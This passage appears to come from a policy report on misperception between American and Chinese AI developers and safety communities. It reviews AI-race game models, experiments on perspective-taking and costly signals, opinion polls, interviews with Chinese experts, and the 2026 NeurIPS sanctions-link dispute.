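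All this assumes that the company would rather hold back if its rival is careful. Jervis illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, in which hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit instead if the others seem unreliable. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so a belief of 80 percent leads to the same choice as one of 55 percent.

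Whether poor information matters therefore depends partly on which game the two countries are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing to human-level AI, which it describes as resting on a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing brings too much risk, offers less than its supporters expect, and makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, beliefs about the rival matter a great deal.

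### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded, to their surprise, that an AI race can be more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's abilities.

In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

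Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the other team's expected payoff from losing would be 0.45. It would do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, because it would then win and expect almost 0.6. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6, where its rival would expect 0.3 from either winning or losing. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. If the gap were only 0.1, the chance would be 80 percent, and if it were 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe without giving its rival a reason to cut safety.

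A team that knows only its own capability takes care if it is strong, because it expects to win, and cuts corners on safety if it is weak. A reckless team is therefore likely to win only if both teams are weak. When capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does (a high μ), two weak teams are a rarer combination than two closely matched ones, so keeping capabilities secret is safer than sharing them. Teams that don't even know their own capability are the safest, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win.

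Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Learning the rival's capability raises the risk in the top two rows but lowers it in the bottom row, where cutting corners is a powerful way to win but enmity is moderate. Enmity matters more: when both capabilities are public, halving it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 16 points, whereas revealing the rival's capability never changes that chance by more than about 11 points. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust, so a policy of hiding capability could do more harm by increasing enmity than it prevents.

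Their model also leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a number, m, that sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one of two evenly matched states gives up a tenth of the possible safety to move faster, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 88 percent when m is 20.

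When a small lead does little to decide a race, two states that know they are close have little reason to cut corners. A state that doesn't know its rival's progress may still take risks because it thinks it is behind. Public knowledge of each side's progress therefore makes less decisive races safer, though it makes very decisive ones more dangerous. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, the switch came at a decisiveness (m) of 6. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented part of the missile race of the 1950s by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, but that its public launch of Sputnik set off a space race.

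They expect races to be less decisive early in a field's history and more decisive near the end. It is hard to say how far along frontier AI is. Developers can partly predict the gains from more computing power, which suggests a decisive race, but a new training method could still let a trailing developer jump ahead.

A wide and well-known gap doesn't always reduce risk, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a state that is behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version in which a wider gap raised the risk when hostility was high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fall behind in a simulated race take more risks.

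Both race models leave out agreements, which are a major reason for wanting contact. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms that have agreed to slow down but can hide a new system for a while before releasing it. The longer a firm can hide a system, the larger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. In that setting, seeing a rival's capability early helps to sustain the agreement.

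### Capability, intentions and safety practice

The theories disagree most about whether knowing a rival's capabilities helps. They come closer to agreeing that accurate knowledge of its intentions helps, although a deceptive rival can make them hard to learn.

| | Knowing the rival's capability | Knowing its intentions | Knowing its safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral model | Can alarm, because defensive work may look offensive | Helps most | Helps, as a sign that the rival isn't racing at any cost |
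| Deterrence model | Helps a government judge the threat | Helps, if the rival can't fake them | Helps, but an aggressive rival may take advantage of restraint |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Often harms; can help if enmity is low and cutting corners pays | Helps if it lowers enmity | Can tempt a rival or calm it |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Helps unless small leads are very decisive | Helps if it lowers enmity | Can tempt a rival or calm it |

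The race models don't allow for mistakes about safety practice, so the entries for it are inferred from the models' arithmetic. In the example with a gap of 0.3, a leader known to insist on a safety level of 0.9 gives its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it. But if enmity is below about a third, the rival does better by letting that leader win. News that a competitor is careful is therefore good for safety only when enmity between the rivals is low. The news would also have to be detailed, because even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out.

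Cutting contact would hide a rival's intentions and private safety decisions much more than the abilities of its released models. Each country would still be able to learn what the other's released models can do, which is the kind of information that can make a close race more dangerous, but would lose much of the information that might lower enmity.

Safety researchers could try to avoid the problem by discussing only precautions, but these are hard to separate from capabilities. For example, a report on how well safeguards stopped a model from helping to design a pathogen also reveals much about what the model could do without them.

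## Experiments on how people judge a rival state

The race models assume that people draw sensible conclusions from what they learn about a rival. Researchers have tested this in both China and the United States by giving randomly chosen groups different information or instructions and comparing their answers. The results give little reason to hope that better information alone will correct mistaken beliefs.

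### Seeing a dispute from the other side

People often suggest avoiding misunderstanding through perspective-taking, which means trying to see a situation as the other side does. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this on members of the public in the United States and China. They described military confrontations in the South China Sea and Hawaii, and asked about each side's motives and the best response. Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation.

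People in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. Chinese respondents had a much lower opinion of American intentions than Americans had of Chinese ones. Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate.

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of psychological research for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) explains that the Chinese respondents saw a conciliatory step as a sign of weakness. They already tended to interpret American actions as displays of resolve rather than trust, and perspective-taking strengthened that tendency. This makes sense if people use their existing beliefs to imagine a rival's thoughts. Someone who thinks Washington wants to contain China will imagine an American official planning containment,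 and the exercise supplies no new facts that might change their mind.

Existing beliefs may therefore explain the difference between the two countries better than culture does. Kertzer and colleagues collected their data in 2016, before American opinion of China worsened, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese participants did. Repeating the experiment would test this.

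*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, an experiment with 6,292 Americans on international agreements, found that prompting people to consider China's or India's point of view modestly increased support for cooperation, but only among those with weak ties to a political party.

In 1961 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, noticed that Soviets and Americans had very similar distorted pictures of each other. He called this a mirror image and warned that it could become self-fulfilling.

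People can also go wrong by assuming too much similarity. In one experiment that Abbe describes, American adults wanted less military activity in the South China Sea but generally believed that Chinese citizens wanted to escalate. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people assumed that Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on stereotypes. Neither group had evidence of what Chinese citizens wanted. A safety expert who assumes that Chinese colleagues share every American worry may be guessing in the same way, as may an official who assumes that they share none.

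The effect of taking another person's perspective depends a lot on whether people think they are competing. Students in China's Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Those who took the partner's perspective sent more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. But in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both people were good at perspective-taking gained more together and had more peaceful outcomes. The participants negotiated face to face, which may have let them check their guesses about each other.

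Reminding people of reassuring facts doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked respondents to consider factors that theorists expect to calm a rivalry, including trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms. One prompt described how each side's fears feed the other's, much as a well-meaning participant in unofficial talks might. None of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

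### When a friendly gesture works

If imagination and reminders do little, a government could try to reassure its rival by taking a risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this idea in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. They had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play a game for money at Purdue University, which produced 8,046 observations.

In each game, the computer paired two players at random and secretly assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Each player knew the chance that the other was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). The players then chose whether to cooperate or defect, saw each other's choices, guessed each other's type and played a second round.

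In the second round the payoffs, in dollars, were:

| Player's choice | Benign player, if the other cooperates | Benign player, if the other defects | Hostile player, if the other cooperates | Hostile player, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Defect | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A hostile player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A benign player should cooperate only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, because at exactly 50 percent the player earns an average of 50 cents either way. Two benign players who don't trust each other can therefore end up with 33 cents each instead of a dollar each.

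The first round gave the players a chance to build trust. Its payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. When the stakes are tiny, a hostile player risks little by pretending to be friendly to cheat in the second round. When the stakes are very high, even a benign player may be afraid to cooperate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose theory the game tests, argued that there is always a medium-sized first step that lets benign players identify each other, however little they trust each other at first.

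Yoder and Haynes found that cooperative gestures worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperation was better evidence of good intentions when the stakes were higher. Players recognized this, and their trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes.

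But players cooperated much less than the theory predicted, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favored cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the theory predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round. Starting trust also strongly affected cooperation, although under Kydd's theory low trust shouldn't prevent reassurance. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes.

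If governments behave similarly, publishing a glossary of AI terms would do little to reassure a rival, because a government determined to race could publish one too. Halting the training of a frontier model would be strong evidence of restraint but might be too risky to offer first. Letting the other country's testers examine an older closed model would be stronger evidence than a glossary and less risky than a halt. The results also suggest that it is best to make such gestures before trust collapses.

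People who make a gesture may overestimate its effect. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which players could pay to show that they were determined to stand firm. Determined players were more likely to pay, but their opponents did not back down as the payers expected. An American company that makes an expensive concession on safety could assume that the Chinese government has understood it, and interpret a lack of response as hostility.

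Governments usually make such judgments in groups, which may worsen the problem. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. An official who learns something reassuring at a conference may therefore have trouble persuading a committee.

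### Power and accusations

Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a country that feels strong worries more about its rivals. In survey experiments in China and the United States, respondents imagined leading either a powerful country or a weak one, and then judged a neighbor that was acquiring nuclear weapons. Those who imagined leading the powerful country found the neighbor more threatening.

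Pomeroy's explanation is that power makes people rely more on intuition and pay less attention to outside information. In the Chinese survey, a sense of power strengthened the effect of existing beliefs that others were aggressive. In the American survey, it made respondents more sensitive to losses and gave them a greater sense of urgency, which helped explain why they saw more danger.

Pomeroy also found that Russian elites who thought their country's power was rising were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats. American Cold War documents showed a similar pattern. These two findings are only correlations, but they concern people close to power as well as ordinary citizens. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, and in one of them people with a military advantage felt less threatened.

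If Pomeroy is right, a secure American lead in AI might not reassure Washington enough for it to reopen contact, and Chinese progress might make Beijing more anxious. Each government would also pay less attention to outside information as its decisions began to matter more.

Public accusations can also do lasting damage. *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China. Respondents read about a trading partner that had kept or broken its promises, then said whether they supported trade with it. Broken promises reduced support more than kept promises increased it, and made the partner seem much less trustworthy. This mostly held whichever country the partner was.

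Respondents also became less willing to trade after reading about a partner's bad behavior in military affairs or human rights, though its record on culture and the environment mattered less. So a dispute over warships could reduce support for cooperation on AI safety, even if nobody has broken a promise about AI. If people react to safety news as they do to trade news, a report that one Chinese company hid a failed test could reduce support more than a report of a well-run test would increase it.

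### Claims about national thinking styles

Abbe also argues that Americans and East Asians tend to think differently. In many studies, Americans explain people's behavior by their character, while East Asians give more weight to the situation. Abbe suggests this may give Chinese observers a slight advantage in understanding a rival.

The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, participants were asked to move objects around a grid, some of which the experimenter couldn't see. About 65 percent of the American participants asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once, compared with one Chinese participant. But when other researchers gave a similar task to British and Taiwanese participants, both groups made similar errors. Another study compared Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks and found very few differences.

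Many of Abbe's claims rest on broad averages. Some of the evidence for East Asian thinking comes from people in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and the Chinese participants were better educated than the Chinese population as a whole. People from China's rice-growing south handle conflict differently from those in its wheat-growing north. Abbe acknowledges these problems and adds that journals tend to favor studies that find differences. Such averages are a poor guide to what an engineer at Shanghai AI Laboratory thinks, especially one who spent ten years in California.

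### What this means for contact

These experiments give reason to doubt that better information will correct people's wrong beliefs about a rival. People can interpret a new fact to fit an old suspicion, and a committee may barely react to it. Even people who do understand the other side can use that understanding to compete. When researchers paired Chinese and Korean negotiators with Americans and Canadians, negotiators who considered the other side's culture got more for themselves but didn't increase the total to be divided.

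But most of the experiments tested imagination, reminders or brief news reports rather than contact. Contact can allow what Abbe calls perspective-seeking, as distinct from perspective-taking. Perspective-seeking means finding out what the other side thinks and correcting one's own guesses, for example by asking a company's engineers why it published no safety test. The experiments that found perspective-taking harmful gave participants no chance to do this.

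The participants were also mostly students or members of the public, facing an invented crisis or playing for a dollar. This may matter less than it seems. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared how political elites and ordinary people had responded to 162 experimental treatments, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger et al., 2023) found no evidence that hypothetical situations substantially change results, but did find that adding detail to a scenario weakened the effects. An official with a full briefing might therefore react less strongly than a participant who has read a paragraph.

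None of these experiments was designed to study AI researchers, so the findings are harder to apply to them. Researchers know more than the public about what a safety test can prove, and some have friends in the other country. They may also have more at stake, since they could lose their lead or their funding if a rival succeeds.

### An experiment with safety researchers

A direct test would recruit AI safety researchers in both countries and randomly assign them different amounts of contact. Suppose 600 volunteers, half from each country, form three groups of 200. For three months, each person in the first group works with a partner from the other country to check whether an open model refuses dangerous requests equally well in English and Chinese. People in the second group do the same work with a partner from their own country and read a briefing on the other country's safety practices.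 The third group has neither a foreign partner nor a briefing. People who choose foreign collaborators may already know more, and random assignment would keep that from skewing the results.

Before and after, all the volunteers would estimate how likely it is that certain checkable claims are true, such as that a particular Chinese or American company published a safety test in the past year. The organizers could score each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a false claim a 90 percent chance would score 0.81, and someone who gives it a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. To test their second-order beliefs, volunteers would also guess how those in the other country had answered questions about their own views, such as whether their government should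 warn its rival of an AI accident.

The volunteers would then advise a government during simulated incidents, some accidents and some deliberate attacks. They would see the same clues and choose whether to ask the other government for an explanation or to retaliate. The incidents need to include attacks because otherwise a volunteer who trusted everyone would look well informed.

If people with foreign partners were no more accurate than those who had read the briefing, documents would be a good substitute for contact, at least on those questions. If they were more accurate but gave the same advice, the problem would lie in how people turn beliefs into decisions. The organizers should also compare volunteers who began with high trust and those who began with low trust, since contact might help the first group but deepen the second group's distrust.

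With 200 people in each group, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points in the share of people who chose to retaliate. It could easily miss a smaller difference, and it would probably need more people because partners influence each other. Some Chinese volunteers might need their employers' permission. Volunteers in both countries would probably be friendlier to the other side than their colleagues are, so the results might not apply to the most suspicious people.

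## What surveys and interviews show about each side's beliefs

The evidence so far about the two communities' beliefs comes from surveys and interviews, not experiments. Pollsters have often asked people in both countries about AI, but have rarely asked what they think people in the other country believe. Interviews show that some Chinese experts are seriously worried about AI, but they don't show how many are.

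### How to measure a misunderstanding

To find out whether one group misunderstands another's views, a researcher needs to know what the second group believes and what the first group thinks it believes. In a hypothetical survey, 200 safety researchers in each country say whether a company should delay releasing a model until it has checked that the model won't resist being shut down. They also guess how many of those surveyed in each country said yes. The misunderstanding is the difference between one group's guess about the other and the other's actual answers.

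| | Said yes | Average American guess | Average Chinese guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| American researchers | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Chinese researchers | 70% | 35% | 60% |

The two groups' own answers differ by only 10 points, but the American researchers underestimate the Chinese figure by 35 points. They also underestimate their own colleagues' figure by 10 points, so about 25 points of the error are specific to the Chinese. The Chinese researchers underestimate the American figure by 15 points and their own colleagues' by 10, so they have little distrust specific to Americans.

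Averages can hide errors. If half the Americans had guessed 40 percent for the Chinese and the other half 100 percent, their average of 70 percent would have been right, although every guess was off by 30 points. The researcher should therefore also report how far off the typical guess was. With 200 people in each group, chance could move the share who said yes by up to about 7 points, so a gap of 35 points would be convincing, but a gap of 5 points could be due to chance.

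Most surveys about AI would fill in only the "Said yes" column.

### What the two publics think

The polling firm Ipsos regularly asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 35 percent of Americans. By 2024, the figures were 83 and 39 percent, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the 2025 figures above 85 percent for China and below 45 percent for the United States. Both publics have become more positive, and the gap between them has stayed above 40 points.

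These findings could be misread as showing that Chinese people aren't worried about AI. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in Malaysia's The Star, contrasts Chinese optimism with Hollywood's alarm over a new Chinese video generator.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argued in the magazine Asterisk in May 2026 that foreigners misread these polls. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs, and the government told them the change was inevitable. Many people learned from this to grab each new opportunity before it disappeared, which the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality. In 2023, over 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, many of them afraid of becoming obsolete. Someone who feels this way may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, much as an earlier generation would have said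 learning English was. In the Chinese figures Qian cites, 95 percent are willing to accept AI and 49 percent believe it will replace jobs.

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* also describes growing anxiety about AI, visible in Chinese internet search data. But Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and its results only partly support Qian. China is among the most excited countries, and fewer than half of its respondents say AI products make them nervous. Fear of missing out might not show up as nervousness about a product, so it would be better to ask people whether they would still want to use AI if their colleagues didn't. Qian also gives no data on what Americans think Chinese people feel, so it is plausible but unproven that Americans misread those feelings.

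Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Chatbot users were less likely than nonusers to be unsure, but exactly as likely to say China was ahead.

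Those who put China ahead were wrong if they were thinking of the best models, since both CAISI and DeepSeek itself have placed DeepSeek's V4 model months behind the leading American models. Some may have been thinking of robots or factories instead. The third who weren't sure may have been the best calibrated, since most people know little about the subject.

Another poll from around the same time seems to contradict Pew's. According to Futurism, the British firm Public First found that 51 percent of Americans thought their own country was leading, 24 percent chose China and 25 percent didn't know. Those figures total 100, so the poll apparently didn't count "about equal" as an answer. That could explain why the American share was higher than in Pew's poll, but not why China's was 12 points lower, because removing an option shouldn't make the others less popular. The wording or the choice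 of respondents must have mattered too. The results differ enough that people can support different claims about what Americans believe by choosing which poll to cite.

Neither poll asked Americans what Chinese people believe. A 2025 survey of the Chinese public by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center came closer, though it wasn't about AI. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) contrasts the results with Americans' tendency to think that China wants to build a new world order and push the United States aside. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese respondents had much more nuanced and flexible views.

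Americans who talk about what "China" wants usually mean its government, but the survey asked ordinary citizens, so it does not quite measure a misunderstanding. The American belief may also be partly right. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 69 percent of Chinese respondents called their country the greatest in the world, a higher share than among Americans.

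### Students and researchers

Public opinion is a poor guide to expert opinion. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73 percent of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States expected AI to improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of American adults. On the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. On these questions, American experts' views are closer to those of the Chinese public than to those of the American public. Comparing the two publics therefore provides very weak evidence of how the two countries' safety researchers differ.

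The most detailed survey of educated young people in China is more than two and a half years old. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Only 35 percent supported a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed one. In American polls from 2023, 51 to 61 percent of adults supported a pause.

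The students look less worried about AI than Americans on some questions but more worried on others, so a journalist could have used the survey to support either conclusion. About 17 percent of the students thought AI could threaten human survival, while 44 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll had called such an outcome at least somewhat likely. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI last, as did Americans in a similar survey. Corvino and Li also copied one question word for word from an American poll, about whether people worried in daily life about AI's effects on them. In that poll, 72 percent of American adults had said they worried little or not at all, compared with 49 percent of the students.

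Some of these differences must come from comparing elite students with a whole population, and 2024 with 2023.

Nearly 61 percent of students disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". This is the most important result for contact between the two countries, and it is hard to interpret. Corvino and Li take it as support for cooperation, which is probably what many of the students meant. But students who thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed.

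Surveys of working researchers in China are rarer. Corvino and Li cite a 2023 survey in which the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing group run by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, questioned students and scholars in AI-related fields. Seventy-six percent thought "strong AI", which included human-level AI and superintelligence, was possible, but most didn't expect it before 2050. Few researchers in either country would give the same answers today.

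A good survey of the two safety communities would ask both the same questions at the same time, an approach that has worked on other subjects. In January 2026, for the study *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, about military AI and how much they trusted the major powers. The questions measured people's own attitudes. The survey could also have measured misunderstanding directly by asking Americans to guess how many Chinese respondents opposed weapons that kill without human control, and asking Chinese respondents to guess the same about Americans.

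Carnegie Endowment (2013) surveyed elites and the public in the United States and China about their views on security. It reported that most respondents were not hostile to the other country, and warned against letting the extreme opinions common on social media drive policy. *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (Carnegie Endowment, 2015) returned to the subject. No one appears to have published a similar study of AI safety researchers. The field is small enough that a few hundred answers from each country would be very informative.

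### Interviews with Chinese experts

Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can ask people what they mean. This would have been especially useful during the years when outsiders couldn't tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western scientists' concerns about extreme risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). By 2024 there was growing evidence that they did, so Americans who haven't revisited the question since 2021 may have outdated views.

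In June 2026 the WIRED reporter Will Knight attended the annual conference of the Beijing institute BAAI and wrote *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. Other outlets repeated the story widely, most often quoting the line that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", meaning a disaster so bad that the public would turn against the technology for decades. But the line came from a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) makes clear. The speaker, Stephen Casper, joined the conference by video.

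The Chinese experts were more measured. *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA* (Bai, 2026), an Italian account of Knight's report, quotes Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Lin expects AI to help hackers at first and defenders later, and thinks shared standards would be easier to develop if countries understood the risks in similar ways. An anonymous source at a leading Chinese AI company said safety worries were one reason the country's most advanced models were no longer open. That may well be true, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves.

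Participants at the conference worried most about criminals using AI for cyberattacks, which they thought more likely than the machine revolt of science fiction, according to a Polish account, Spider's Web's *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI* (2026).

Foreign reporters are also more likely to meet Chinese experts who speak good English and go to international meetings. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Chinese AI researchers fit that description, and that 60 percent of them worry about losing control of AI, compared with 20 percent of the other 800. The figure for the whole group would be 28 percent, but a visiting journalist would probably estimate something close to 60. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS writes in Xiao and colleagues' collection that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. Xiao has met many of them in unofficial talks, which may attract people who already think that the two countries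 face the same dangers.

Americans have a similar problem with their own sources. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen specialists on Chinese AI, who disagreed about how seriously Chinese companies take human-level AI. It therefore isn't always possible to say which American beliefs are mistaken. Thompson had also met many people in the AI industry who began "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that depended on what China would do. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that some influential people are more confident in their views about China than their knowledge warrants.

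### Political pressure on answers

People in China may not tell a stranger what they think. Corvino and Li kept their survey anonymous, but the students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. The students' strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched the government's position. Corvino and Li point out that Americans also favor regulation, so the students' support for regulation, at least, may have been sincere.

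Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is not doing enough to control AI." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample, but it would suit a survey of Chinese engineers well.

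Scientists who speak in public face the same pressure. Logogram says that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message when told to, but have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. AI risk seems to be one of these. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The interview makes the newspaper's later attack on Amodei's plan look less like contempt for caution in general.

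Translation problems affect surveys as well as standards. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese phrase for "frontier AI". Transformative AI means AI that changes society profoundly, while frontier AI may mean only the best models available today, so a student could easily fear one and not the other.

### From what experts say to what others do

Even a sincere and well-translated answer may not predict what a laboratory, a company or a government will do. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and has said that society should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development. Yet Logogram finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that safety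 and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory does much of China's best testing for dangerous abilities. The two leaders sound equally concerned, so an American would need to look at their laboratories' work to learn whose models had been through serious safety tests.

Concordia AI's regular reports are useful because they cover what people do as well as what they say. Its 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* found that 11 research groups had written a substantial share of the country's papers on frontier safety, so the work was fairly concentrated. A new edition came out in July 2026 with a companion website, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. All of this is in English, so if Americans think that nobody in China works on safety, the reason is not a lack of documents they can read. Concordia promotes cooperation between the two countries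 and has an interest in showing that China takes safety seriously, but anyone can check the papers it counts.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* also describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. These experts would say yes, like many Americans, if a survey asked whether loss of control was a real risk, but they would probably seem much less worried if it asked what the government should spend money on first. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extreme AI risks, collected Chinese statements about them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection can't show how common such views are, because its compilers were looking for people who were concerned.

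Some Chinese scientists who worry about AI have access to the country's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, later warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. But the briefing doesn't show that the leaders share his concern. Chan observes that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015. Chan attributes this partly to Chinese companies' shortage of computing power, which makes runaway self-improvement seem distant.

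Several Chinese developers signed the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, but none had fulfilled them by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of Chinese industry pledges. AI Frontiers calls compliance patchy around the world, though an American might take the Chinese record as proof that Chinese companies never meant what they said. To learn whether Chinese companies are unusually careless, a researcher would have to score every company that signed, including the American ones, against the same list of promises.

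## Recent episodes in which one side may have misread the other

In three recent disputes, what people believed about the other country can be compared with the record. One was over an AI conference's rule on sanctions, and another was over access to an American model that is very good at finding security flaws. The third, which has gone on for years, is over whether the two countries are racing to build superintelligence.

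These disputes can't show how often Americans and Chinese misread each other, because they became well known only when something went wrong. Nobody wrote news stories about the years when the same conference published its rules and no one objected. Even a fair sample of three disputes would prove little. If misreading played a part in only 40 percent of disputes, all three would still involve it about 6 percent of the time. Individual cases are more useful for testing whether something always happens, such as whether a prompt correction always ends a dispute.

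### The NeurIPS sanctions link

On March 23, 2026, the California foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for authors that linked to a search tool from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow. American organizations may not provide services to anyone on OFAC's strictest list, which names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), and NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. Another list only stops Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies. Because the handbook linked to the tool without distinguishing between the lists, it appeared to shut out dozens of Chinese organizations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

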